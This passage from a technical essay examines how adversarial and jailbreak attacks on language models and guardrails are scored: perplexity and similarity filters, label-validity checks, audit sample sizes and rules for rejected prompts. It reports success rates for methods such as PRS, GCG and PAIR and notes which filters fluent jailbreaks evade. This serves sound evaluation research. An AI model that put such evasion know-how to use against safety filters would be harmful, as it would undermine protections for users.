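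Xu and colleagues set a separate BERTScore threshold for each of their classification tasks, from 0.924 for spotting duplicate questions to 0.938 for one of the tasks on whether one sentence follows from another. Each threshold is the average BERTScore of the adversarial sentences for that task in AdvGLUE, the older collection they were trying to improve on. This is better than choosing a number by eye, because the AdvGLUE attacks had already been carefully filtered. But since each threshold is an average, a good part of AdvGLUE itself will fall below it. Xu and colleagues exempted AdvGLUE from the filter and applied only the 15% rule to its successor, AdvGLUE++, so the attack sets in their comparison did not all meet the same standard.

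The range of useful thresholds is narrow. Xu and colleagues inspected AdvGLUE++ sentences that scored below 0.85 and found that their meaning had changed significantly, so less than a tenth of the scale separates "clearly altered" from "acceptable". The choice within that range can still affect which attack appears stronger. On one inference task, PromptAttack was more successful at high thresholds, but AdvGLUE++ was more successful at thresholds of 0.85 or lower. Xu and colleagues argue, reasonably, that success with altered sentences is meaningless, but a reader still needs to know the threshold to interpret the comparison.

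The 15% rule is also stricter on short sentences than on long ones. Changing one word in a six-word sentence exceeds the limit. PromptAttack's editing instructions often allow two changed words, but that stays within 15% only if the sentence has at least fourteen words. Attackers that follow the instructions fully will therefore lose many of their attacks on short sentences, while an attacker that changes only one word each time will keep more.

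### A perplexity limit that doesn't depend on any tested model

Jailbreak researchers face a more extreme form of this difficulty, because their attacks range from polite prose to strings of random symbols. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) propose a common limit for all these attacks. They object to measuring fluency with the target model's own perplexity, because the scores then can't be compared across targets. Adversarial text can also fool a neural network used as the scorer, just as it can fool the target.

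Their alternative only counts pairs of tokens. They went through about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text and recorded how often each token followed each other token. The probability of a token is then:

P(token | previous token) = times the pair occurred ÷ times the previous token occurred

with one added to every pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. This is called a bigram model, the simplest useful kind of n-gram model. Boreiko and colleagues move a window of eight tokens along the prompt and compute the perplexity of the seven adjacent pairs inside it. If any window exceeds 38,276, the prompt fails. They chose that number so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass, and they confirmed that about the same share of realistic user prompts pass too. Longer sequences of up to six tokens separated attacks from natural text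 less well, because most long sequences never occur even in a trillion tokens.

They tested five attack methods on ten small open models with 300 harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) in three conditions: without the limit, with the limit applied to finished attacks, and with the limit built into the process of making them.

| Attack method | No limit | Filtered afterwards | Limit applied during creation |
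|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search over tokens) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG (search guided by the target's internals) | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (evolves whole prompts) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (extends the request token by token) | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper's summary line gives 9% for GCG after filtering, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates, and their mean is about 1%.)

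PRS is by far the strongest method, but filtering its attacks after the search makes it look like the weakest. Nothing in its original search discouraged rare token pairs, so PRS used them freely and the filter rejected all of its attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues restricted the search to substitutions that stayed under the filter's limit, PRS found different attacks that worked nearly as well. Results filtered afterwards therefore depend partly on an attacker's strength and partly on whether its attacks happen to meet a rule it was not given. SelfPrompt and PromptAttack both filter afterwards. An evaluator who uses such a filter can give every attacker the rule in advance, score each draft and request a new one when it fails, as Boreiko and colleagues did when they adapted PAIR.

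The limit also changes comparisons between targets. Without it, PRS succeeded on 95% of requests against Llama3-8b and 97% against Llama3.1-8b. With the limit applied while the attacks were being created, the rates were 80% and 96%. Filtering the attacks afterwards would have given 0% for both and hidden this difference.

A limit based on the target's own perplexity was just as effective in a smaller test on Llama2-7b, where either kind of limit cut attack success from 90% to 62%. But the attacker needed about four and a half times as much computation to meet the limit based on the target's perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a fixed computing budget could mistake this need for extra computation for robustness.

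A prompt can pass the bigram limit without being fluent, because the bigram model only covers pairs of neighbouring tokens. The adapted PRS attacks on Llama2-7b still end in a jumble of mostly real words. Their median perplexity, measured with Llama2-7b itself, was 56,338, down from 784,487 without the limit. Those figures come from eight-token windows, so they aren't directly comparable with SelfPrompt's limit of 74 for whole sentences, but 56,338 is far too high for normal prose either way. The bigram limit is a shared and reproducible rule, but it is much too lenient to tell a well-written paraphrase from a clumsy one.

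### Why a minimum standard doesn't make attack sets equal

A threshold sets only a minimum, so two sets of prompts can both pass it and still differ greatly in quality. A threshold alone therefore can't ensure the comparable quality that Pei and colleagues claim it does.

In a hypothetical example, the fluency scores of two attacker models, A and B, follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.08. A's scores average 0.85 and B's average 0.70.

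| Fluency threshold | A's prompts accepted | A's average after filtering | B's prompts accepted | B's average after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.85 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 0.69 | 98% | 0.85 | 55% | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 73% | 0.89 | 11% | 0.84 |

SelfPrompt's threshold of 0.69 removes almost half of B's prompts and leaves roughly two thirds of the original gap. The average scores of the remaining prompts correspond to perplexities of about 12 for A and 34 for B. A threshold of 0.80 narrows the gap further but keeps only one in nine of B's prompts, and those are hardly typical of B. To make fluency equal, the evaluator would have to match the two sets, for example by dividing the scale into narrow bands and keeping the same number of prompts from each attacker in each band.

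Attack strength is separate from fluency and closeness in meaning, and filtering can make it less equal between attackers. Suppose attackers A and B each write 50 bold rewrites that succeed 60% of the time against a fixed target, and 50 timid ones that succeed 5% of the time. Both sets then have an ASR of 32.5%. A writes well, so 45 of its bold rewrites and 48 of its timid ones pass the filter. B's bold rewrites work just as often but are clumsier, so only 10 of them pass, along with 48 timid ones. Among the accepted prompts, A's ASR is about 32% and B's is about 14%. If each model had been attacking itself, the filter alone would have made B look more robust than A.

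Attacks that pass the same fluency filter can still differ in strength. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled prompts from four jailbreak methods, all aimed at the same target system, and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. Nearly all of the removed prompts came from GCG, which kept 213, while the other three methods each kept 1,038 or 1,039. Among the remaining prompts, 28.6% of GCG's worked, compared with 39.8% to 42.7% for the other methods. Those three methods had similar success rates after filtering, but their rates were already similar before it.

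A perplexity filter often rejects either nearly all of a method's prompts or almost none. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) tested prompts that a language model had reworded to draw factual errors from a target. The original questions had an average perplexity of 3.88 and the reworded ones 3.25, so the rewording made them slightly more fluent. With a limit of 5.65 based on the original questions, all the reworded prompts passed and every prompt from a baseline method failed. Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreak prompts gathered from more than forty public sources, and it flagged none of them in 3,000 test records. That filter was designed to catch GCG strings, about 90% of which have a perplexity above 1,000.

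This matters for the problem that Pei and colleagues set out to solve, because modern language models nearly always write fluently. In Boreiko and colleagues' results, the attack in which a language model rewrites the request had the same ASR with and without the limit. When all the attackers are capable models, a fluency threshold is still worth having, but it will mostly catch accidents such as broken formatting or repeated text. The remaining differences between good and mediocre attack writers are mostly in what their sentences mean and how they mislead, which perplexity doesn't measure.

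A stricter filter also changes the target's measured robustness. Against Llama2-7b, PRS succeeded on 63% of requests under the limit that passes 99.9% of natural text. In a smaller test with 50 requests, success rates above 25% were hard to reach when the limit passed only 95%. An evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on this choice by recomputing the ranking at several thresholds. If the order of the targets changes between fluency thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75, the ranking depends partly on the filter setting.

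### One threshold for different kinds of text

A fluency threshold causes another problem when the test covers several subjects. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and a well-written sentence about an obscure protein can be harder to predict than a badly written one about football. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google, warns that no single limit may suit all topics, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

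*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of ordinary passages and of passages that an attacker plants in a collection to make a question-answering system give poor answers. Ordinary passages had a mean perplexity of 20.1 (standard deviation 13.9) in a financial collection and 13.3 in a general-knowledge collection. The adversarial financial passages averaged 11.4 (standard deviation 1.9), so they were more predictable on average than the genuine ones. A perplexity limit of 34 would reject a fair number of genuine financial passages and practically none of the adversarial ones.

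The financial result suggests a bias in the fluency score. The scorer is a language model, so it tends to give higher scores to text that resembles language models' writing. The filter may therefore remove more prompts from an attacker that imitates the dense style of real specialists than from one that rewrites everything in generic prose. An attacker from the same family as the scorer may also have an advantage, although none of these studies tested for that.

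SelfPrompt applies one fluency threshold to general, medical and biological sentences, although its own box plots show that fluency depends on the domain. In domains with lower fluency, a smaller share of sentences passes, and those that pass probably have more familiar names and simpler terms. This makes it harder to interpret Pei and colleagues' finding that the same model's robustness differs between domains. Fluency may also depend on the label. About two thirds of the base sentences are deliberately false, and "Alan Turing plays in the logic position" is likely to have a higher perplexity than the true version. If the filter rejects more of the false sentences, the mix of labels in the test shifts, perhaps by a different amount for each model.

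The rejection rate depends even more on language than on subject. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests, the bigram filter rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Korean or Chinese. The Chinese translations are unlikely to have been more fluent than the English originals. The bigram model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, was made mainly for English, and such tokenizers often break other scripts into tiny pieces that follow one another predictably. The filter is therefore probably not measuring fluency at all in Korean and Chinese.

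A better approach is to set the limit by its error rate on genuine text of the same kind. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) did this with 735 prompts from real users, choosing one limit that wrongly flagged 1% of them and another that flagged 5%. It then tested the filter on prompts designed to make a model produce very long answers. At the 1% setting, the filter caught every successful prompt from a method that generated text with a random mapping, but missed a third of those from a method built on a diffusion language model (one that refines a whole text in several passes). A limit defined by its error rate has a clear meaning whatever the scoring model, unlike a bare figure such as 74 or 5.65. Its precision depends on the sample size, though. One per cent of 735 is about seven prompts, so a few unusual users could move the limit considerably.

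In a classification test, the evaluator can use the base prompts as the genuine text. SelfPrompt could have measured the perplexity of several thousand unaltered sentences from each knowledge graph and set a separate limit for each graph, so that 99% of its base sentences passed. The alternative is to limit how much the perplexity may rise from each base sentence to its rewritten version. The filter would then reject a sentence about an obscure protein, which has high perplexity even before rewriting, only if the attacker had raised its perplexity by more than the limit.

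## Checking that a rewritten prompt still tests the same thing

A rewritten sentence may pass a fluency and fidelity filter even though its correct answer has changed, as with the Turing sentence that has "opera" in place of "logic". The evaluator therefore has to check separately that the original answer is still correct.

### Why similarity scores miss reversals

The instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" becomes dangerous if "withhold" changes to "administer". Frias found a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two versions in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026). SelfPrompt's minimum fidelity score of about 0.90 would let the change through if its embedding model scored the pair the same way.

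Frias tested a program that checks whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing. All 56 edits that changed the meaning scored between 0.83 and 0.9997. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so no threshold separated the two groups much better than guessing.

The scores overlap because changing one word is usually enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement can replace nearly every word. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that similarity scores mainly reflect topic and leave out information such as negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

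Better embedding models help to some extent. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the best two of nine set-ups scored the paraphrase higher in roughly 80% to 90% of comparisons, though the test had only ten pairs of each kind. In ordinary writing, reversals share more words with the original than paraphrases do, and on edits of that kind one of the two best models did no better than chance.

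Raising the fidelity threshold can therefore make matters worse, since it tends to reject free paraphrases first and one-word changes that reverse the meaning last. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite true and false claims using persuasion techniques. One false claim became the slogan "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" It was still false, but its BERTScore was 0.45, far below PromptAttack's thresholds of 0.92 and above. Leite and colleagues decided against a similarity filter and had people check the labels instead.

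Antonyms cause the same trouble in sentiment tests. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares its own method, LLM-ATTACK, with two older ones, TextFooler and BAE. In one film review, BAE changed "some fine acting" to "some bad acting", and both human evaluators judged the new sentence invalid. BAE uses an older language model, BERT, to predict which words would fit the gap, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

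BAE made that swap under its original settings. Wang and colleagues also ran both older methods under LLM-ATTACK's stricter limits, which include a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9. On short film reviews, BAE's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 59.2% to 16.2%. LLM-ATTACK's was 25.5%, so BAE ranked above it under BAE's original settings but below it under equal limits.

Even with these limits, the evaluators' judgments matched the original label for only 77.2% of BAE's successful attacks and 78.3% of TextFooler's, compared with 89.1% of LLM-ATTACK's and 90.2% of unaltered reviews. Since the evaluators disagreed with the label on about a tenth of unaltered reviews, the rewriting accounts for roughly 13 points of BAE's 22.8-point shortfall.

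### An instruction with two incompatible demands

SelfPrompt's instructions make label changes more likely. Pei and colleagues tell the attacker to paraphrase a sentence without changing its meaning, but they also say that the new sentence "should be classified into a different label from the current one" and name the two acceptable labels.

Those labels describe facts, and a sentence that means the same as a true one is also true, so no rewrite can literally meet both demands. Pei and colleagues presumably wanted sentences that a model would misclassify, a goal that PromptAttack's instructions state directly. But an attacker that follows SelfPrompt's wording literally has to change the facts.

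Such a change can be as small as one word. In the prompt that Pei and colleagues use for the classification step, the example of a true sentence is "Albert Einstein discovered the Theory of Relativity", and the example of a predicate error replaces "discovered" with "disproved". If an attacker made this edit, a target that answered "predicate error" would be right but would still be marked wrong.

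This could also explain why GPT-4o lost much more accuracy on its own rewrites than GPT-4o-mini did on its own. GPT-4o may have more literally followed the instruction to change the label. Exchanging sentences between the two models wouldn't show whether the sentences had changed facts or were only misleading, because either would lower both models' accuracy. Someone would have to read a sample to tell the difference. SelfPrompt has no step that checks the label.

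### How AdvGLUE screened its prompts

AdvGLUE, the collection PromptAttack's developers used for comparison, is the best-documented example of checking labels by hand. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked five standard language tasks with automatic methods and put the successful attacks through four steps.

1. Each prompt had been written against one of three older classifiers, and it also had to fool the other two. Evaluators can use this rule to choose prompts for a shared attack set.
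2. A program discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. For attacks on whole sentences, it kept those with the highest BERTScore.
3. For each task, 100 crowd workers labelled 20 unaltered examples and saw the right answer after each one. Only those who got at least 85% right could continue, which left between 33 and 70 workers per task.
4. Five of these workers labelled each remaining prompt. It stayed in the collection if at least four of them agreed and the majority chose the original label.

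Wang, Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If pairs of annotators agree 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. Average kappa for each of the five tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 before curation and from 0.44 to 0.67 after. Part of this rise is automatic because the fourth step removes the prompts on which annotators disagreed, so the figures from before curation better indicate how ambiguous the attacks were.

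The "curated ASR" counts an attack as successful only if the prompt also survived all four steps. The filter rate is the share of successes that did not survive, or 1 − (curated ASR ÷ ASR). The results for film reviews and for MNLI, a task on whether one sentence follows from another, were:

| Attack method | Reviews: ASR | Reviews: curated ASR | Reviews: filter rate | MNLI: ASR | MNLI: curated ASR | MNLI: filter rate |
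|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO (substitutes from a dictionary of meanings) | 89.1% | 8.3% | 90.7% | 78.5% | 3.5% | 95.6% |
| TextFooler (words with similar embeddings) | 95.4% | 9.0% | 90.6% | 61.5% | 1.6% | 97.6% |
| TextBugger (misspellings) | 88.1% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 69.4% | 8.9% | 87.1% |
| CompAttack (a mix of word-level changes) | 31.9% | 4.0% | 86.6% | 68.6% | 3.1% | 95.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK (words that BERT predicts) | 39.8% | 4.0% | 89.8% | 65.0% | 2.6% | 96.1% |
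| T3 (changes to an internal encoding of the sentence) | 97.7% | 10.5% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 3.4% | 96.3% |
| SCPN (paraphrases with a set grammatical structure) | 65.4% | 6.9% | 89.5% | 87.7% | 6.8% | 92.3% |
| AdvFever (fixed rephrasing rules) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 60.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 86.6% |

On MNLI, T3 had the highest success rate before curation and TextBugger had the fourth highest. After curation, TextBugger had the highest rate, more than twice T3's. TextBugger and TextFooler were eight points apart before curation, but afterwards TextBugger's rate was nearly six times TextFooler's.

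Wang, Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that about 90% of the attacks changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Their breakdown of the word-level attacks doesn't support this. On film reviews, 61.5% of the successful attacks were rejected because they didn't fool the other two classifiers, and 16.0% because they changed too many words. Annotators disagreed about another 8.1%, and only 3.9% had a clearly changed label. Most of the rejected prompts never reached a human reader, so the filter rate is a poor measure of how many were invalid.

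The prompts that did reach the annotators are more informative. The breakdown gives these shares for film reviews:

| Attack method | Annotators disagreed | Label had changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| TextFooler | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| CompAttack | 37% | 12% | 50% |
| TextBugger | 18% | 4% | 78% |

All of these prompts had passed the limit on changed words, yet the share whose correct label had changed ranged from 4% to 25%. Readers can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be, but a substituted word may mean something else. The first step probably raised these shares by favouring prompts that work on several models. Such a rule also favours invalid prompts, because a sentence whose correct answer has changed will "fool" every competent classifier.

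Some of the changed labels may be the annotators' mistakes, since the majority vote of qualified workers was right only 85% of the time on unaltered MNLI examples.

### What unequal validity does to the scores

Suppose attackers A and B each write 1,000 prompts for a task with two possible labels. The correct answer has changed in 5% of A's prompts and 25% of B's, which is close to the difference between TextBugger and SememePSO. The target answers 80% of each attacker's prompts correctly.

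| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid prompts | 950 | 750 |
| Wrong answers to valid prompts | 190 | 150 |
| Prompts with a changed correct answer | 50 | 250 |
| Correct responses scored as failures | 40 | 200 |
| Recorded successes | 230 | 350 |
| Recorded ASR | 23% | 35% |

The scorer counts 40 correct responses as failures under A and 200 under B. It also counts 10 wrong responses as correct under A and 50 under B because they happen to match the old label. If A and B were two equally robust models attacking themselves, B would look 12 points less robust. In an attacker-by-target grid, B would look like the stronger attacker.

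If *q* is the share of prompts with a changed answer and *f* is the target's true error rate, then:

recorded ASR = *f* + *q*(1 − 2*f*)

The addition is largest when *f* is small, so invalid prompts raise the recorded error rates of the most accurate targets most. This shrinks the differences between targets, even when every target faces the same attacker. Under B, targets with true error rates of 5% and 20% would get recorded rates of 27.5% and 35%, which halves the gap between them. With three labels, as in SelfPrompt, the addition is somewhat larger, because a wrong answer to a changed prompt may match neither the old label nor the new one.

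An attacker that tries many rewrites and keeps the most successful one can turn a low rate of invalid prompts into a substantial one. Leite and colleagues tested 15 persuasion techniques and found that fewer than 1.5% of the rewritten claims had flipped from true to false or the reverse. They also simulated an attacker that picks the most damaging of the 15 versions of each claim. If each version had an independent 1.5% chance of flipping, about 20% of claims would have at least one flipped version to pick (1 − 0.985^15). Against this attacker, the fact-checking models' accuracy fell below 17% on one benchmark even when they had the right evidence, which is too large a drop for flips alone to explain.

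### Automatic label checks in TaeBench

Human checks like AdvGLUE's are expensive, so later work has used models for much of the checking. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive comments. An attack is valid here if the rewritten comment is still abusive but the classifier doesn't flag it. One invalid attack changed "incompetent idiots running Seattle" to "capable geeks running Seattle", even though it came from a family of attacks that required a sentence similarity above 0.84.

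Zhu and colleagues ran 25 attack recipes against three classifiers they had trained and collected 936,742 rewritten comments. They removed duplicates, then comments with grammatical errors, then those that a trained model rated as unnatural. Finally, they kept only the comments that two other models both classified as toxic. After each step, people rated a random sample of 200 comments.

| Step | Comments left | Removed at this step | Rated toxic by people | Rated natural by people |
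|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attacks | 936,742 | – | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 49.3% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 10.6% | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness check | 401,782 | 5.5% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity check | 264,672 | 34.1% | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The grammar and naturalness checks made the comments read better but did not make them more valid. Only the toxicity check improved validity, and it also removed many valid comments. Before this check, people judged about 12% of the comments non-toxic, but the models rejected 34%. Judging by the ratings, roughly three quarters of the rejected comments were still toxic.

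The models that check validity are themselves toxicity classifiers, so they are likely to reject the comments whose abuse is hardest to detect, which are also the strongest attacks. An automatic validity check like this can therefore weaken the set of attacks, perhaps by different amounts for different attackers.

Zhu and colleagues then tested four widely used systems on the retained comments. On those derived from Wikipedia discussions, the ASR was 77.2% for Llama Guard, 36.2% for Detoxify, 21.7% for OpenAI's moderation service and 8.9% for NeMo Guardrails. About 6% of the retained comments were not toxic according to the human ratings, so a perfect classifier would let them through and get an ASR of about 6%, not far below NeMo's. These invalid comments hardly affect Llama Guard's result, but they make it hard to tell how much a system could improve on NeMo.

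NeMo's low rate came with many false positives. It flagged 60.3% of a separate set of harmless comments rewritten to look toxic, compared with 3.5% for Llama Guard.

Zhu and colleagues also used the comments to train classifiers to resist attacks. Training on the filtered set cut one classifier's ASR from 75.0% to 14.6%, while training on an equally large unfiltered set cut it to 16.6%. For Detoxify, the unfiltered set worked slightly better. Checking labels seems to matter less when training a classifier than when measuring its robustness.

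Using more models as checkers doesn't remove the need for people. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) compared 14 language models as validators. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, and only 2% were caught by every model. Models can therefore agree because they all miss the same errors.

### Checking that a harmful request is still there

The equivalent check for a jailbreak prompt is whether the rewritten version still requests what the base prompt did. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o the original request and the rewritten prompt and has it judge whether they have the same objective, comparing the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential details.

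A rewritten prompt can use a fictional setting or another language and still preserve the original intent, but sharing a topic or keywords with the original is not enough. A prompt that now asks about prevention, for example, has lost the original intent. Qi and colleagues also tell GPT-4o not to use the original prompt to fill gaps in the rewritten one, which is an easy mistake when it is given both. Partial or ambiguous cases count as not preserved.

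They apply this check only when the target is a guardrail, a separate model that labels incoming prompts safe or unsafe. The check is essential for guardrails because "safe" is the right label for a rewritten prompt that has lost its harmful intent. When the target is a chatbot, their judge instead scores how fully the response meets the original request.

That scoring rule keeps harmless answers from counting as successes, but invalid prompts still distort the score. Suppose a quarter of the rewritten prompts have become harmless and the target complies with 20% of the others. A judge that compares responses with the original request will record an ASR of 15%, which makes the target look more robust than it is. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will record 40% if the target answers all the harmless prompts. Invalid prompts can therefore bias a jailbreak ASR in either direction,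 but in a two-label classification test they raise the ASR for any target that is right more than half the time.

Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, use a multiple-choice test instead. They show GPT-4o a rewritten prompt and a list of 22 harmful requests, two from each of 11 categories, and ask which request the prompt contains. GPT-4o chose correctly 86.59% of the time, where guessing would give about 4.5%. The 86.59% matches 381 correct answers out of 440, the number of prompts they made by combining 20 templates with 22 requests. They describe it as a result on 20 instances, but 20 right-or-wrong answers can't produce that percentage.

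One advantage of the multiple-choice test is that the checker isn't told which request the prompt came from. However, it mostly tests whether the rewrite kept the topic. A request for instructions that was rewritten as a question about prevention would still resemble its original more than the other 21 options. A harder version would add two options, a harmless question on the same topic and "none of these". GPT-4o also wrote the prompts it was checking, and it may recognise its own phrasing more easily than another model's.

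### Auditing a sample from each attacker

Since automatic checks make mistakes, the evaluator should have people read a random sample of each attacker's accepted prompts. A pooled sample could hide a difference like the one between A and B.

The readers shouldn't know which attacker wrote a prompt or how the target responded. In *EST-PRM* (2026), a test of models that grade mathematical reasoning, three annotators judged 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of attack or the scores. Their agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. The study reports the percentage of invalid solutions for each attack (3.6% for one that adds unnecessary steps) and excludes those solutions from the final analysis.

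Readers should also label the rewritten prompt before they see the original, because knowing the expected answer makes it easy to read that answer into an ambiguous sentence. Leite and colleagues showed their annotators the evidence for each claim but hid the original wording. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models can spot a flaw planted in a research design, validators first compared the designs without the answer, then saw it and marked the item valid, ambiguous or invalid. The evaluator can mix unaltered base prompts into the sample to measure how often readers disagree with the official label even when the prompt hasn't been rewritten.

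The usual formula for the sample size is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is a guess at the invalid rate, and *d* is the margin of error the evaluator will accept at 95% confidence. The last two rows below use a different calculation, for comparing two attackers with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Purpose of the audit | Prompts per attacker |
|---|---|
| Estimate an invalid rate near 5% to within 3 points | about 200 |
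| Estimate an invalid rate near 10% to within 5 points | about 140 |
| Estimate an invalid rate near 25% to within 5 points | about 290 |
| Tell a rate of 5% from one of 25% | about 50 |
| Tell a rate of 5% from one of 10% | about 430 |

Fifty prompts per attacker are enough to reveal a large difference, and 200 are a reasonable default. Leite and colleagues had 30 claims for each of 23 techniques and dropped the 8 techniques that preserved the label 80% of the time or less. If a technique preserved 24 of 30 labels, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%, so chance may have decided some of those exclusions. Even if all 60 prompts in a sample are valid, the true invalid rate could still be as high as 5%.

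How precise an audit needs to be depends on the gap in ASR between the targets. In the two-label example, with a true error rate of 20%, an uncertainty of 5 points in the invalid rate produces an uncertainty of 3 points in the recorded ASR. That is small enough to compare two targets that are 15 points apart, but too large if they are 2 points apart.

Successful attacks determine the score, but they are also the most likely to be invalid, so auditing only them would exaggerate the overall invalid rate. Among the items that all three of the strongest models failed in *Tampered ML*, validators judged only 52 of 79 valid (66%), a lower rate than for other items. However, a purely random sample may contain too few successes. If the ASR is 10%, a sample of 200 would include only about 20.

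Evaluators can estimate how many prompts are invalid by sampling successes and failures separately and weighting each result by the size of its group. Suppose that 100 of an attacker's 1,000 prompts succeeded. The evaluator audits all 100 and finds 40 invalid, then audits 100 of the 900 failures and finds 4 invalid, which suggests that 36 of the 900 are invalid. The estimated invalid rate is 76 in 1,000, or 7.6%. Without weighting, it would be 44 in 200, or 22%. Removing the invalid prompts leaves 60 successes among an estimated 924 valid prompts, so the attack success rate falls from 10% to about 6.5%.

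## Deciding how rejected prompts count

Suppose an attacker model rewrites 1,000 base prompts, and the checks for fluency, fidelity and validity reject 300 of the rewrites. The attack success rate (ASR) then depends on what the evaluator does about the 300 base prompts that have no acceptable attack. The evaluator has four options:

- dropping: leave out those base prompts and compute the ASR on the other 700
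- replacement: put the original prompts back and count the attacks on them as failures
- regeneration: have the attacker write new versions until enough of them pass
- common subset: keep only the base prompts for which every attacker in the comparison wrote an acceptable attack

All four rules give the same result if the checks reject nothing. This happened in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), where language models paraphrased true and made-up statements to mislead a classifier, and the validity check excluded none of their rewrites. When the checks reject some prompts, the choice of rule can decide which target looks more robust.

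### How dropping and replacement can reverse a ranking

Let *a* be the acceptance rate, the share of an attacker's prompts that pass the checks, and let *s* be the share of those accepted prompts that succeed against the target. Then:

ASR with dropping = *s*

ASR with replacement = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

Here *b* is how often the target gets the restored base prompts wrong. In PromptAttack, Xu and colleagues use replacement and exclude every sentence that the target mislabelled before the attack. This makes *b* close to zero, so their ASR is about *a* times *s*.

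Suppose models A and B each attack themselves:

| | Acceptance rate | Success among accepted prompts | ASR with dropping | ASR with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 40% | 70% | 70% | 28% |

Dropping rejected prompts makes B look much less robust than A, while replacing them makes B look much more robust. Dropping estimates how often the target fails when it faces an acceptable attack, at least on the base prompts that this attacker managed to rewrite. Replacement estimates how often a single draft from this attacker is both acceptable and successful. Replacement is a reasonable way to measure an attacker, but when a model attacks itself, writing unusable attacks makes it look robust.

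The order reverses whenever one target has the higher success rate but the other's acceptance rate is higher by a larger factor. Here, B's success rate is 1.4 times A's, but A's acceptance rate is 2.25 times B's. If the acceptance rates were within 10% of each other, only targets whose success rates were also within about 10% of each other could change places.

The two rules can give very different results. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) reworded questions about a supplied document to make the target give an answer that the document didn't support. A rewrite counted as a success only if another model also judged it equivalent to the original question. In one small test with the loosest of six similarity limits, the GCG search fooled Gemma3-1b on every question the model had originally answered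 faithfully, but only about one rewrite in fifteen passed the equivalence check, so the ASR was 6.7%. Dropping the rejected rewrites would have raised it to 100%, because every accepted rewrite had worked.

Sharma and colleagues also report "adversarial accuracy", which they define as the share of all questions whose rewrite is equivalent to the original and still gets a faithful answer. Under this definition, a rejected rewrite lowers the target's accuracy, but it counts as a failed attack in the ASR. The published numbers don't seem to follow the definition. On one dataset, Gemma3-1b answered 56.2% of the original questions faithfully, GCG's ASR was 22.2%, and the adversarial accuracy was 43.8%. This matches 56.2% × (1 − 0.222), as expected if a rejected rewrite left the target's original answer standing. Nearly all of the GCG results fit the same calculation, so readers may not be able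 to tell which rule a study used even when it states a formula.

Acceptance rates also vary widely between attacker models. *AutoRed* (2025) had three models write adversarial instructions from a dataset of 50,000 items and kept those that scored at least 5 on an automatic check. Mistral-7B produced 4,512 acceptable instructions, the larger Mistral-Large produced 1,944, and Llama3-8B produced none, probably because of its safety training. If Llama3-8B had been attacking itself, replacement would have given it an ASR of 0%, which looks like perfect robustness. Dropping would have left no prompts to score, so the ASR would have been undefined. Regeneration might never have finished, and the common subset would have been empty for all three models.

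### PromptAttack with and without its filter

In PromptAttack, filtering with replacement reversed a ranking. The table gives each model's average ASR against itself over six classification tasks, with and without the five worked examples in the attacker's instructions. The last column is the filtered rate divided by the unfiltered one.

| Model attacking itself | Worked examples | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter | Share of success kept |
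|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 59.90% | 42.54% | 71% |
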